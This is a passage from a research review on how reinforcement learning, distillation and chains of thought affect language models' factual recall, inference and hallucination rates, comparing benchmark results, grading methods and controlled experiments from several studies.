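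It can't explain the results on HaluEval, where the model has to choose between two answers, but those results are strange anyway. Random guessing would get about 50%, yet Li and Ng report 38.4% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 11.6% for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Either these models strongly preferred false answers or, more likely, many of their responses were incomplete or in a form that the grader couldn't match to either answer. In the second case, the test partly measured whether models followed the required format.

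Li and Ng also read 200 HaluEval responses in which R1 was wrong and V3 was right. They blamed most errors on incorrect steps in the chain. The next most common cause was a correct chain followed by a wrong answer, similar to the mismatch Yao and colleagues describe. These responses are evidence of how R1 fails, but they don't show that R1 reasons worse than V3 overall, because Li and Ng left out the questions that R1 got right and V3 got wrong.

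Four of the six pairs involve distilled models, so they are evidence about imitation. Distilled models did worse in both studies, though the losses were much larger in Li and Ng's. On TruthfulQA, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B gave truthful answers 6.9% of the time, compared with 36.7% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. But DeepSeek made the distilled model from a version of Qwen2.5 specialised for mathematics, so some of this gap may have existed before distillation. A lack of instruction training is a less likely cause, because the ordinary Qwen2.5-7B base model did better than the Instruct version on all three tests.

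Hu and colleagues cite Li and Ng as evidence that reinforcement learning often increases hallucination even after SFT, and describe the matter as debated. But Li and Ng also report that OpenAI's o1 did better than GPT-4o, which doesn't write a long chain before answering, on all three tests (62.4% against 59.0% on TruthfulQA, 70.2% against 62.6% on HaluEval and 56.0% against 53.1% on HalluQA). This counts against a general rule that reasoning models hallucinate more, but it isn't clean evidence for reinforcement learning, because the two products may differ in many other ways.

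Li and Ng also offer a mathematical explanation, based on the fact that a model learns nothing from a question it always gets wrong. This would explain why outcome rewards fail to remove a confident mistake, so they propose rewarding true steps as well. The explanation doesn't account for why training would produce new mistakes.

The two studies are fairly good evidence that distillation makes small models' factual answers worse, and the comparisons by Yao and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning on mathematics without a cold start often does too. For large models, the full recipe seems to improve results on some tests and worsen them on others.

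### Why accuracy and hallucination can rise together

The best-known example is in OpenAI's (2025) system card for o3 and o4-mini, which describes the models' safety tests. On PersonQA, a set of questions about people, o3 answered 59% correctly, compared with 47% for o1, but its hallucination rate was 33%, about double o1's 16%. The smaller o4-mini did worse than both, with an accuracy of 36% and a hallucination rate of 48%, which OpenAI attributed to smaller models knowing less about the world. The differences between o3 and o1 were smaller on SimpleQA, where o3 had an accuracy of 49% and a hallucination rate of 51%, compared with 47% and 44% for o1.

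OpenAI's explanation was that o3 makes more claims overall, and so makes more true claims and more false ones. The numbers fit this. If both rates are shares of all questions, as they appear to be, o1 attempted 63% of the PersonQA questions and o3 attempted 92%. o3 answered another 12% of the questions correctly and another 17% incorrectly, so only about 41% of its additional answers were right, compared with about 75% of o1's answers. It's possible that o3 knew no more than o1 and was simply more willing to guess.

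An outcome reward could produce this behaviour. A wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0, while a guess has some chance of earning 1. In the earlier example, where 4 of 16 responses to the *Dracula* question are right, an abstention would get the same advantage of −0.58 as "Romania". Training therefore does not favour abstaining over guessing unless the developer changes the reward.

OpenAI didn't establish that this was the cause, and said that more research was needed. The result also doesn't show how models trained with reinforcement learning compare with models trained without it, because OpenAI had used it to train both o1 and o3. The programmer and blogger Willison (2025) pointed out that PersonQA is an internal test and that OpenAI seemed to have shared no further details of it. He doubted that the result deserved its many headlines.

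### A test that penalises wrong guesses

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, designed a test that measures knowledge and willingness to guess separately. They work at Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models. The original version had 6,000 questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Models get no documents or search tools, and the instructions tell them to answer only if they are confident. A grading model then sorts the responses into correct (c), partially correct (p), incorrect (i) and abstained (a). The main measures are

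accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

index = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

The index is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. It runs from −100 to 100, and a model that is right and wrong equally often gets 0.

The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partly right answers and abstentions. Unlike OpenAI's figure, it leaves right answers out of the denominator. By this definition, o3's rate on PersonQA would be 33/41, or about 80%, and o1's would be 16/53, or about 30%.

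Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, one of the strongest models of late 2026, gives a worked example. On the leaderboard in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, it has an index of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%. Let A be its accuracy. It failed to give the right answer on a share 1 − A of the questions, and 11% of those responses were wrong. So

A − 0.11(1 − A) = 0.54

which gives A = 0.65/1.11, or about 0.586. The model therefore answered about 58.6% of the questions correctly and 4.6% incorrectly. On the other 36.8%, it abstained or was partly right.

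Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had a higher accuracy (68%) but a lower index (46). It must have answered about 22% of the questions incorrectly, which gives a hallucination rate of 22/32, or roughly 69%. Per 100 questions, it gave about 9 more right answers and 17 more wrong ones than Gemini 4 Carbon. Gemini ranks higher on the index because a wrong answer lowers the score by as much as a right answer raises it. Claude might still be the better choice for a user who can easily check every answer.

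The same contrast appears in newer models. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, November 2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra was second only to Claude Fable 5.2 in accuracy but had a hallucination rate of 59%. The cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol had a rate of 55%, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon had a rate of just 4% on a slightly earlier leaderboard. All of these are reasoning models, so training a model to reason doesn't seem to make a high hallucination rate unavoidable. Developers' choices about when a model should abstain probably matter a lot.

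A low rate doesn't necessarily indicate knowledge, either. On the older version of the test, Artificial Analysis found the lowest rate, 1%, in MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model that wasn't using reasoning. A model that declined every question would have a rate of 0% and an index of 0. Jackson and colleagues note that an index of 0 would have ranked fourth out of 36 models in 2025.

The best models in November 2025, GPT-5 and Grok 4, answered 39% of the questions correctly, with hallucination rates of 81% and 64%. Accuracy has since risen to 68%, on a harder version of the benchmark. Artificial Analysis (2026) removed the questions that had become too easy and those it had made public, and Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists 3,000 private questions in the current version. The rise in accuracy therefore probably understates the improvement. But newer models also have different pretraining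 and may be larger, so the trend isn't evidence about reinforcement learning in particular.

A comparison of one model with its reasoning on and off would be more useful. Artificial Analysis tests GPT-6 Astra both ways (*AI Model & API Providers Analysis*), but its headline results compare only levels of reasoning effort. More effort makes little difference at the top of the range. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 68% at its maximum setting and 67% one level lower. On the older version, GPT-5.5's accuracy was 57% and 56% at its two highest settings, and GPT-6 Astra's index was a point lower with more effort. Allowing some reasoning instead of none may help much more, as it did when Gekhman and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Flash.

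### From a score to a claim about inference

We can't tell from a gain in accuracy alone whether the model recalls more facts or combines them better. Suppose a two-hop question requires two facts, and the model recalls each with probability r, independently of the other. If it recalls both, it combines them correctly with probability s. If we ignore shortcuts, its accuracy is r²s.

With r = 0.7 and s = 0.9, accuracy is about 44%. If training raises r to 0.8, accuracy rises to about 58%, a gain of 14 points with no improvement in inference. Perfect inference with the original recall would raise accuracy to only 49%. Most of the room for improvement on such questions is in recall, so a large gain is a reason to suspect better recall.

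The scores above are even less informative about s than this example suggests. AA-Omniscience is designed to test recall. Yao and colleagues describe the questions in SimpleQA and TriviaQA as combinations of simpler ones, but don't report separate results for questions that require more inference. Accuracy can also drop because a model loops, abstains or breaks the required format, even if its ability to combine facts stays the same.

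A researcher could make answer scores a closer measure of inference by asking about each of the two facts separately, keeping only the two-hop questions for which the model recalls both facts before and after training, and requiring an answer to every question. A gain on that set couldn't come from recalling a fact the model couldn't recall before, or from abstaining less often, but it could still come from association, as with the *Things Fall Apart* question.

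## Finding where a gain in accuracy comes from

A model that answers more factual questions correctly after training may have acquired new facts, become better at recalling facts it had already stored, or become better at inferring answers from facts. Suppose a model used to answer "Romania" to the *Dracula* question and now answers "Ireland". It may have learned from the training questions that Bram Stoker came from Dublin. It may have stored that fact before training but only now be able to recall it. Or it may always have been able to recall that Stoker wrote *Dracula* and that he came from Dublin, but used to base its answer on the title and now infers it from those two facts.

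Researchers can rule out some of these explanations in advance. If they remove the tested facts from the training questions, the model can't have acquired those facts during that training. If they also forbid chains of thought and ask one-hop questions, they leave little room for inference. If they invent the facts, they know which ones the model has stored and which combinations it has never seen. Studies using the first two methods have mostly found better recall, while the best evidence of better inference comes from studies using invented facts.

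### Whether the model has the missing facts

Better recall can help only if the model has stored facts that it fails to produce. Calderon and colleagues designed their test of Wikipedia facts to measure this. They asked each question eight times and counted a fact as stored if the model usually got it right in at least one of two tasks that supplied the preceding passage. They allowed no chain of thought in those tasks, so that facts the model had inferred would not count as stored.

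In the strongest models, most of the missing facts were stored but couldn't be recalled. Such facts made up more than 70% of GPT-5.2's failures, even with a chain of thought. The problem doesn't go away as models grow. From the smallest to the largest of Google's Gemma 3 models, the share of facts that weren't stored fell from 85% to 23%, while the share that were stored but couldn't be recalled even with a chain rose as high as 33%. Obscure facts were the hardest to recall. Gemini 3 Pro stored 94.5% of the facts from rarely visited pages and 99.5% of those from popular ones, but without a chain it recalled 63.3% of the stored obscure facts, compared with 84.6% of the stored popular ones. So reinforcement learning could improve accuracy a great deal without teaching a model new facts.

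Chains of thought recovered 40–65% of the facts that reasoning models had stored but couldn't recall directly, compared with only 5–20% of the facts they hadn't stored. In nearly all the reasoning models, chains made the model more likely to give at least one right answer and also more consistently right. More varied answers could explain the first effect, by giving the model more chances to hit the right answer, but not the second. In Gemma 3, which wasn't trained specifically for reasoning and was told to think step by step, chains made at least one right answer more likely but made the model less consistent. This suggests that the benefit depends on training, although Calderon and colleagues point out that the models also differ in size and data.

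Inference is harder to rule out. Calderon and colleagues favor recall because the questions need only one fact. But they also describe how a model could infer where Oasis played their first gig from the band's Manchester origins and the Boardwalk's reputation as a club there. A model that has not stored a fact has probably stored fewer related facts too, so inference, like recall, would work better for stored facts. Recall is the simpler explanation, but the experiment can't distinguish it from inference.

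### Training recall without a chain

Yang and colleagues avoided this ambiguity in *Beyond Reasoning* by forbidding chains of thought. They trained three small open models to answer one-hop questions with a single name or phrase. Each model gave five answers per question, a larger model (Qwen2.5-72B) judged each answer right or wrong, and the researchers used GRPO to update the model based on these judgments. For Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, they trained on 10,000 questions. They compared each of the 3,610 test questions with the most similar training questions and removed the 310 that asked for the same fact as one of them.

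The table shows the percentage of Natural Questions test questions that each model answered correctly. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trained the model on the reference answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trained it to prefer the reference answer to its own most common wrong answer. Rejection fine-tuning had the model generate answers repeatedly, then trained it on the correct ones.

| Model | Before training | SFT | DPO | Rejection fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
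|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.2 | 29.5 | 30.5 | 36.7 | 46.4 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 22.8 | 25.4 | 23.1 | 25.3 | 36.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.4 | 23.7 | 22.9 | 27.0 | 34.1 |

Reinforcement learning also raised the scores of four larger models, one with 72 billion parameters, by 12 to 17 points. Its advantage over SFT was smaller on PopQA, a set of questions about obscure entities, where SFT came within two points of it for all three small models.

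Giving the untrained model more computation when it answered improved accuracy less than reinforcement learning did. Taking the most common of 32 answers barely helped, because when a model is wrong, its most common answer is usually wrong too. Asking the untrained model to think step by step helped more, but not consistently.

Leaving answer style aside for now, better recall is the natural explanation for the gain. The design rules out new facts and written inference. A model can still make a short inference internally, but one-hop questions rarely need one.

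Yang and colleagues treated two questions about different subjects as different facts even if they had the same answer, so training could have taught the models which answers are often right. This probably explains little of the gain, because models trained on one set of questions generally improved on the others too.

### Which answers the training recovers

Yang and colleagues looked at the test questions that the models got wrong before training, to find out where the new right answers came from. They had sampled 128 answers to each question from the untrained models. A model could fail a question in the main test even if most of its samples were right, because the main test always used the most likely next token. After training, the models correctly answered about 52% of the questions with 9–16 right samples and about 84% of those with at least 65. They correctly answered 6–13% of the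 questions even when none of the 128 samples was right.

The pass@k results support the same conclusion. The trained models did as well with one or two attempts as the untrained models did with 16 or 32. By k = 256, most of the gap had closed. Yang and colleagues conclude that training mainly took answers that the models could already produce, but rarely did, and made them the most likely answers. The narrowing gap alone is weak evidence for this, since pass@k rewards guessing when k is large. The repair rates are more convincing, because they show that training helped most where the model had already been close.

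Yang and colleagues trained separate models on equal numbers of questions from groups of different difficulty. The most useful questions were those that the model had never answered correctly in 128 samples. Training on these produced 83% of the gain from the full training set, compared with 70% for questions of middling difficulty and 31% for those that the model usually got right.

Training can teach a model to answer a question even when 128 samples contained no right answer. Suppose the model answers a question correctly once in 500 attempts on average. There is a 77% chance that 128 samples will all be wrong. Training makes 40 attempts at each question (five in each of eight passes through the data), so about 8% of such questions would produce a right answer at some point even if the odds never improved. One success in a group of five gets an advantage of +2, which strongly reinforces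 that answer and makes the next success more likely.

SimpleQA was the only question set on which no method helped much, and Llama's score fell from 5.4% to 4.7% after reinforcement learning. Yang and colleagues blame the scarcity of right answers, which leaves most groups with nothing to reinforce. That can't be the whole explanation if training works on questions with no right answer in 128 samples. Models trained on the other question sets also improved little on SimpleQA, even though their training had gone well. A more likely reason is that these small models never stored most of the facts needed to answer SimpleQA's questions.

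### Training recall with a chain

*Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, by Melody Ma and John Hewitt, describes a similar experiment in which the model did write chains. Ma and Hewitt applied RLVR to GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, using questions from TriviaQA. They had another model extract a single answer from each response and checked whether that answer contained the reference answer. By this measure, accuracy rose from 60.1% to 70.0% on TriviaQA and from 30.7% to 34.9% on Natural Questions. The rise on SimpleQA, from 3.5% to 4.1%, could have been due to chance. SFT on the model's own successful chains raised accuracy less, to 63.8% on TriviaQA.

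Training did not noticeably improve the reasoning in the chains. On TriviaQA they grew from 94 tokens to 107 on average, but when the trained model correctly answered a question the original had missed, it often just named the answer sooner. Columbia University's *Helping Language Models Reason to Remember the Knowledge They Already Have*, a plain-language account of the work, gives an example about the author of *Plain Tales from the Hills*. The original model considered Rabindranath Tagore, then settled on "Abdul Hamid". The trained model wrote "Rudyard Kipling" and stopped, which is recall rather than inference. Ma and Hewitt reasonably regard better reasoning and better-calibrated answers as two ends of a spectrum, since a model may be right to skip a long chain when it knows the answer.

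Accuracy on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts, rose only from 25.5% to 27.6%. If a two-hop question requires recalling two facts, and recall of each improved by a factor of about 1.14, as accuracy on Natural Questions did, then accuracy on HotpotQA should have risen by a factor of about 1.29, to 33%, even with no improvement in inference. This comparison is crude, because the two sets ask about different facts and some HotpotQA questions can be answered using shortcuts, but it gives no sign that the model got better at combining facts. On StrategyQA, whose true-or-false questions require unstated steps, accuracy rose from 71.5% to 74.5%, which could reflect better recall, better inference or both.

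### Working through a hierarchy of facts

Models can recall some facts more easily if they recall related ones first. For example, each medical code belongs to a numbered range within a chapter. Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* that reinforcement learning teaches models to navigate such structures. When asked what code 57.95 means, a reasoning model recalled the chapter, then the range from 57.0 to 57.99, and then the procedure, replacing a urinary catheter. Non-reasoning models tended to answer immediately and get it wrong.

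On MedConceptsQA, a multiple-choice test of medical codes, DeepSeek-R1 scored 77.8% and DeepSeek-V3 54.1%, a gap of 23.7 points. Zhang and colleagues then told both models to recall the code's general category and structure and consider each option before choosing. V3 rose to 71.7% and R1 to 79.2%, which narrowed the gap to 7.5 points. V3 had evidently already stored much of the knowledge it needed to answer the questions.

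It's less clear that the hierarchy itself caused the improvement. The original prompt limited V3 to a single letter, while R1 still wrote its usual chain of thought first. A second prompt allowed an explanation, but only after the answer, and the gap was 15.8 points. Only the structured prompt had V3 write out its reasoning first, so some of the benefit may have come from writing before answering.

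This is not purely recall either. A model that knows that codes from 57.0 to 57.99 concern the bladder can reject an option about the knee without remembering what 57.95 means, which would be a useful kind of factual inference.

Zhang and colleagues also asked V3 and R1 for the nearest common category of two patent codes. V3 recalled the paths through the hierarchy more accurately than R1 when they were short, but less accurately when they were long. This fits the idea that reasoning models are better at following a series of facts, but the test had only 20 questions at each length.

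Zhang and colleagues say plainly that these comparisons between released models don't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. They therefore ran a controlled experiment with PopQA:

1. They counted how often each question's subject and answer appeared near each other in Dolma, a large public collection of training text.
2. For training, they chose 731 questions whose subject and answer never appeared together and that the model Qwen3-8B had got wrong three times.
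3. For the test, they chose 208 questions whose subject and answer appeared together more than 100 times, but that the model had also got wrong three times.
4. They kept the relations separate. The training questions asked about directors, authors and genres, for instance, and the test questions about composers, fathers and capitals.

After reinforcement learning, the model answered 21 of the 208 test questions correctly (10.1%). After SFT on the same training questions, it answered two correctly (0.96%). The training contained none of the tested facts, so the model must have recalled facts it already had or inferred the answers from them.

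The starting score of 0% is due to how Zhang and colleagues chose the questions, and an untrained model might have got a few right on a fourth try. The SFT result suggests that this effect is small. The reward is a bigger concern, because a response earned full marks if an acceptable answer appeared anywhere in it, so a model could raise its score by mentioning several candidates. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that the frequency counts are only a proxy for what was in Qwen's pretraining data.

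They also tested which part of reinforcement learning mattered. Training the model to imitate correct answers it had generated once, at the start, gave 2.4% accuracy. Generating fresh answers for every batch and imitating the correct ones gave 9.6%, about the same as GRPO. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from training on answers the model currently generates, and making wrong answers less likely seems to add little. Yang and colleagues found a much larger advantage for reinforcement learning over imitating correct answers, but they generated new answers only once per pass through the data. That may explain the difference, although a test with 208 questions could also miss a moderate advantage.

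### Combining facts that the model has never seen together

To test inference properly, a researcher needs to know that the model has the separate facts and hasn't memorised the combination. Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, arranged this by writing biographies of invented people. They trained a small Qwen model on some of the facts and supplied others in the prompt. A typical question asked for the occupation of the business partner of a magazine's new chief editor. The prompt identified the editor, and the model had to recall the rest.

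Cheng and colleagues prepared one model with SFT on the component skills, using some questions that needed only memory and others that needed only the prompt, and another with SFT directly on combined questions. The second model scored 90.3% on combined questions that followed familiar sequences of relations, but only 18.4% when a question included a relation absent from its training questions. The model trained on the component skills scored 35.2% and 24.1%, respectively.

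Reinforcement learning on 12,800 combined questions nearly doubled the scores of the model with the component skills, including on unfamiliar relations. It barely improved models prepared on small samples of combined questions, even though they started at a similar level. On unfamiliar relations, reinforcement learning also worked more than twice as well as further SFT on the same questions.

The pass@k curves differ from those for simple recall. When the model had the component skills, the version without reinforcement learning did not catch up even at 512 attempts per question (k = 512). When SFT had already covered the combined questions, reinforcement learning's lead had nearly disappeared by k = 32. Cheng and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning can create a new ability to combine facts, but only if the model already has the component skills.

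The remaining mistakes support this. On questions the model got wrong both before and after reinforcement learning, its first error before training came at a step that depended on the prompt 86% of the time, usually early in the chain. After training, its first error came at a step that depended on memory 70% of the time, usually late in the chain. The model had become much better at carrying the inference forward, and recall had become the main obstacle. Some of this improvement was probably in reading rather than inference, since the earlier model often made up facts instead of taking them from the prompt.

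This is the clearest evidence here that an outcome reward can improve factual inference. It comes from models with up to 3 billion parameters, trained on questions designed to require combining facts. Training on mathematics, or on trivia that can be answered by recalling a single fact, rewards combining facts much less.

### How much of the gain is answer style

A model can also score higher by giving the same answers in a form that the grader recognises. Ma and Hewitt's results show this effect because they report exact matches, where the response must be the reference answer and nothing more, as well as extracted answers. On TriviaQA, the exact-match score rose by 27.1 points and the score for extracted answers by 9.9. On HotpotQA, the gains were 9.5 and 2.1 points. Their reward gave full marks for an exact match and half marks for a response that merely contained the answer, which encouraged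 brief answers. Using exact matches alone would overstate the improvement in recall on TriviaQA by a factor of almost three.

Yang and colleagues used a judge that accepts different wordings, which should reduce the problem. They compared its grades with people's on 100 answers from before training and 100 from after. The judge accepted 45 of the first group and 59 of the second, while people accepted 56 and 64. It never accepted an answer that people rejected, which Yang and colleagues take as evidence that the models hadn't learned to fool it. But it wrongly rejected 11 answers from before training and only five from after, so the trained models' answers were easier to grade. The gain was 14 points by the judge's grades and 8 by people's.

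The samples are too small for those two figures to be precise. If we apply the judge's error rates to Llama's Natural Questions scores, the true scores would be about 37.5% before training and 50.3% after, a gain of roughly 13 points instead of 16. Style would then account for about a fifth of the measured gain. It could account for a larger share of the benefit of training on questions that seemed hopeless, since the judge may have kept rejecting acceptable answers to some of them.

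The problem can be much worse when a program looks for the answer in a fixed place. Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, studied models trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics, where final answers are conventionally put in a box. Some researchers treat higher scores on general-knowledge tests after such training as a sign that the reasoning transfers. Lyu used publicly available programs to grade responses to three multiple-choice tests from four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, before and after training. The average gain was 22.5 points. When Lyu regraded the same responses with a program that accepted any clearly stated answer, boxed or not, the gain fell to 4.0 points. Formatting therefore accounted for 82% of the original gain, or 77% when language models graded the responses instead.

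The original models mostly wrote something like "The correct answer is B", which the programs often failed to recognize. Lyu used his own prompts and applied some of the programs to tests they weren't written for, so the result doesn't mean that 82% of published gains are spurious. In a larger pair of models with a different training recipe, almost none of the gain came from formatting. The check is still easy to run, because it needs only the saved responses and a second way of grading them.

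## Checking the facts stated in the chain

Factual inference has to start from true facts. An evaluator who suspects that training has improved it can therefore check whether the facts in the chains have become more accurate, which answer scores can't show.

### The audit, step by step

Gekhman and colleagues checked the facts in hundreds of thousands of chains. Their procedure is typical, and each step can introduce a different kind of error.

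1. **Split the chain into single claims.** Gekhman and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro extract complete sentences that make sense on their own, leaving out search plans, bare names and remarks about what the question means. How an evaluator divides the text affects the result. "Stoker, a Dubliner, wrote *Dracula* in 1887" is one false claim if left whole, but two true claims and a false one (the date) if split up.
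2. **Drop restatements of the question.** Otherwise a model could improve its score by repeating what it was told. But if the question contains a false assumption, this step hides the fact that the model accepted it. Gekhman and colleagues also dropped claims that stated the answer outright, whether it was the right answer or the model's own wrong one. Without this, a wrong answer would itself count as a false fact, and the link between false facts and wrong answers would be partly circular.
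3. **Check each claim against a source.** Gemini 2.5 Flash searched the web for each claim separately. Its instructions were to call a claim incorrect if it found no evidence either way. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle*, point out that failing to find a source in an open search doesn't show that a claim is false. The rule probably penalises true claims about obscure subjects, which are also the subjects on which models make the most mistakes.
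4. **Let the checker abstain.** Some claims are too vague to judge, and the evidence on others is inconclusive. Forcing a verdict would add errors. However, Gekhman and colleagues discarded chains that the checker couldn't settle, which favours chains with plain, easily checked claims. Under such a rule, a model could appear more accurate just by becoming vaguer.
5. **Compare the checker with people.** Gekhman and colleagues reviewed 10 claims that the checker had called correct and 10 that it had called incorrect, and agreed with every verdict. But a perfect score on 10 claims is compatible, at 95% confidence, with an error rate of up to about 26%.

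Atmakuru and Goyal (2026) did a larger check of this kind in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*. One of them reviewed 200 claims that their checker had labelled false and found that 98% were false. The review didn't measure how many false claims the checker missed. Human judgments aren't perfectly consistent either. Yu and colleagues had two people independently label the steps of 48 chains. Their agreement on whether a step introduced an unsupported premise, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

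An evaluator also has to decide whether to score individual claims or whole chains. *Chemical Chain-of-Thought Functions as a Hallucination-Prone Molecular Scratchpad* (2026) reports that the most accurate of four released models fabricated about one claim in seven when reasoning about chemistry. If errors were independent, only 21% of its 10-claim chains would have no false claims. For a model trained with a process reward, which fabricated 4.3% of claims, the figure would be 64%. A long chain can therefore fail a test that requires every claim to be true, even if each claim is likely to be true.

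No easier method seems to replace checking the claims. In the same chemistry experiments, models whose fabrication rates differed several-fold hardly differed on a common measure of how much a model's answers vary between attempts. Longer chains generally contained more fabrication, but the model trained with a process reward made far fewer false claims without writing less.

### Facts that the chain leaves out

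A claim-by-claim audit can miss a misleading chain in which every statement is true. Suppose a model is asked which country *Dracula*'s author came from. It says that the novel begins in Transylvania and that its villain is a Transylvanian count, then answers "Romania". Both claims pass the audit, but the answer is wrong because the chain never addresses where the author came from.

Omissions are hard to notice even for a checker that reads the whole chain. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested whether six models could find errors in deliberately altered chains about images. The models identified every contradiction and 95.6% of hallucinations, but only 28.4% of omissions.

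Models also leave out information without any deliberate alteration. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026) examined questions that contain an assumption the user wants confirmed. Reasoning models were 2–11% more accurate on average than their non-reasoning counterparts. But in 43% of cases, they selected supporting information, omitted contrary evidence or misrepresented facts in their chains. Of these, only misrepresenting facts always involves a false statement that an audit could catch.

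### Why writing a chain helps recall

Gekhman and colleagues also tested why chains help with questions that need only one fact. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B, all of which can answer with reasoning on or off. They took 1,000 questions from SimpleQA-Verified, a corrected subset of SimpleQA, and 1,000 from EntityQuestions, which is built from templates such as "Who is the author of [X]?" Because they took up to 100 samples per question, they used only four types of EntityQuestions question, whose answers are hard to guess.

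Turning reasoning on raised pass@k for every model on both sets. The gap often widened as k grew, and in some cases, such as Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA-Verified, pass@k nearly doubled. Reasoning therefore let the models reach answers that they almost never produced without it. Studies of reinforcement learning in mathematics usually find instead that gains shrink as k grows. Those studies compare a model before and after training, whereas comparing a model with reasoning on and off doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

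The benefit didn't seem to come from breaking questions into parts. SimpleQA-Verified labels some questions as requiring reasoning or several steps, and Gekhman and colleagues found no evidence that chains helped more on these than on simple ones. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, they couldn't establish that chains helped on the complex questions at all. There were too few complex questions for a precise comparison, but if the benefit came mainly from breaking questions into parts, one would expect some sign of it.

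#### The computational buffer

One explanation is that a longer text allows more computation, which Gekhman and colleagues call the computational buffer effect. In the filler experiment described earlier, meaningless text raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy from 20.6% to 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions.

The model might work better in reasoning mode only because it had more training in that mode. To test this, Gekhman and colleagues left reasoning mode on but wrote the filler sentence only once. The model did better with the longer filler, so length itself helped.

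One question asks when the chemist Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame. The model answered 2019 with reasoning off and 2018, the correct year, with reasoning on, even though its chain only restated the question and planned a web search it couldn't carry out. It also answered 2018 when given filler of the same length, but answered incorrectly when given a single filler sentence.

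On SimpleQA-Verified, the benefit of filler increased with length up to about 2,048 tokens and declined from 4,096 onwards. No amount of filler matched real chains on a summary measure that gives more weight to large values of k.

At a single attempt, though, filler accounts for most of the gain. Real chains reached 27.9% accuracy on SimpleQA-Verified and 56.9% on EntityQuestions, so filler alone produced roughly 77% and 87% of the improvement over no reasoning. These shares are approximate because the figures for real chains leave out 25 and 39 questions, respectively. Even so, they are a reason not to assume that a chain helped because of its content.

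#### Factual priming

The other explanation is that recalling related facts makes the answer easier to recall, which Gekhman and colleagues call factual priming. They tested it in four steps.

1. They extracted the facts from each chain.
2. They removed facts already in the question and any statement linking the question to its correct answer or to the model's own answer.
3. They gave the remaining list to the model and asked the question again, either with reasoning off or with the list in place of the chain.
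4. They compared the results with those for meaningless text of similar length.

The facts helped much more than the meaningless text in both modes, and a short list of them recovered most of the pass@k improvement from full chains. On EntityQuestions, replacing the chain with the list worked just as well as the original. The facts still helped when Gekhman and colleagues removed every mention of the answer, including harmless ones, so leaked answers can't explain the whole effect.

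Gekhman and colleagues' main example is a question about the tenth king of Nepal. With reasoning off, the model answered "Jitari Malla". With reasoning on, it listed all ten kings and correctly chose Birendra. The researchers then turned reasoning off and supplied the facts from that reasoning, except the statement that Birendra was the tenth king. The model again answered correctly. When they replaced those facts with filler, it named the seventh king.

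Priming is evidence that the facts in a chain can affect the answer, but it isn't necessarily inference. Accurate facts can help a model recall an answer while offering little support for it. For example, the names of Nepal's first nine kings don't imply that Birendra was the tenth. Similarly, mentioning that Bram Stoker managed a London theatre might help a model recall that he came from Dublin, but it isn't evidence that he did.

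### Whether false facts lead to wrong answers

If facts recalled in the chain affect the answer, false ones could make it wrong. Gekhman and colleagues called a chain clean if all its checked facts were true, and hallucinated if at least one was false. On SimpleQA-Verified, 41.4% of clean chains ended in a correct answer, compared with 26.4% of hallucinated ones. The difference was larger on EntityQuestions, where the rates were 71.1% and 32.2%.

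Question difficulty could explain much of this. A model that knows little about an obscure novelist is likely both to make false statements about them and to get the question wrong. Gekhman and colleagues therefore compared clean and hallucinated chains for the same question. They used only questions with at least 10 chains of each kind, and left out those on which both kinds were always right or always wrong. They then plotted the accuracy of the hallucinated chains against that of the clean ones. If false facts made no difference, the points would lie around a line with a slope of 1. The fitted slopes were 0.84 on SimpleQA-Verified and 0.86 on EntityQuestions.

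Random noise can also make the slope less than 1. Accuracy over 10 clean chains is only a rough estimate of the model's true success rate, and errors in the horizontal variable flatten an ordinary fitted line. If true success rates were spread evenly between 0 and 1 and false facts had no effect, we would expect a slope of about 0.83 with 10 clean chains per question and about 0.96 with 50. So the strength of this evidence depends heavily on how many clean chains a typical question had.

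Gekhman and colleagues' selection experiment avoids this problem. For each question, they calculated the chance of a right answer when drawing at random from all the chains, from those that stated facts, and from those that stated only true facts. They then averaged each of the three chances over the same set of questions.

| Chains drawn from | SimpleQA-Verified | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
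| All chains | 27.9% | 56.9% |
| Chains that state facts | 30.2% | 58.4% |
| Chains that state only true facts | 31.3% | 59.8% |

Accuracy is higher when chains state facts, and slightly higher again when all the stated facts are true, by 1.1 points on one set and 1.4 on the other. These increases understate the difference between clean and hallucinated chains, because the middle row includes both. But if about half the chains in that row were clean on each question, the difference would be only two or three points, far less than the raw gaps of 15 and 39. Most of the raw gap therefore probably reflects question difficulty.

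Even the remaining difference may not be caused by the false facts. Yu and colleagues note that Gekhman and colleagues observed false facts rather than inserting them, so low confidence or some other property of the chain could explain both the false fact and the wrong answer. Settling this requires a test of dependence, which changes a fact and checks whether the answer changes.

The selection results also simulate what a developer might gain. Selection is not a very practical way to answer questions, because a system that can search the web to verify every fact in a chain could usually search for the answer instead.

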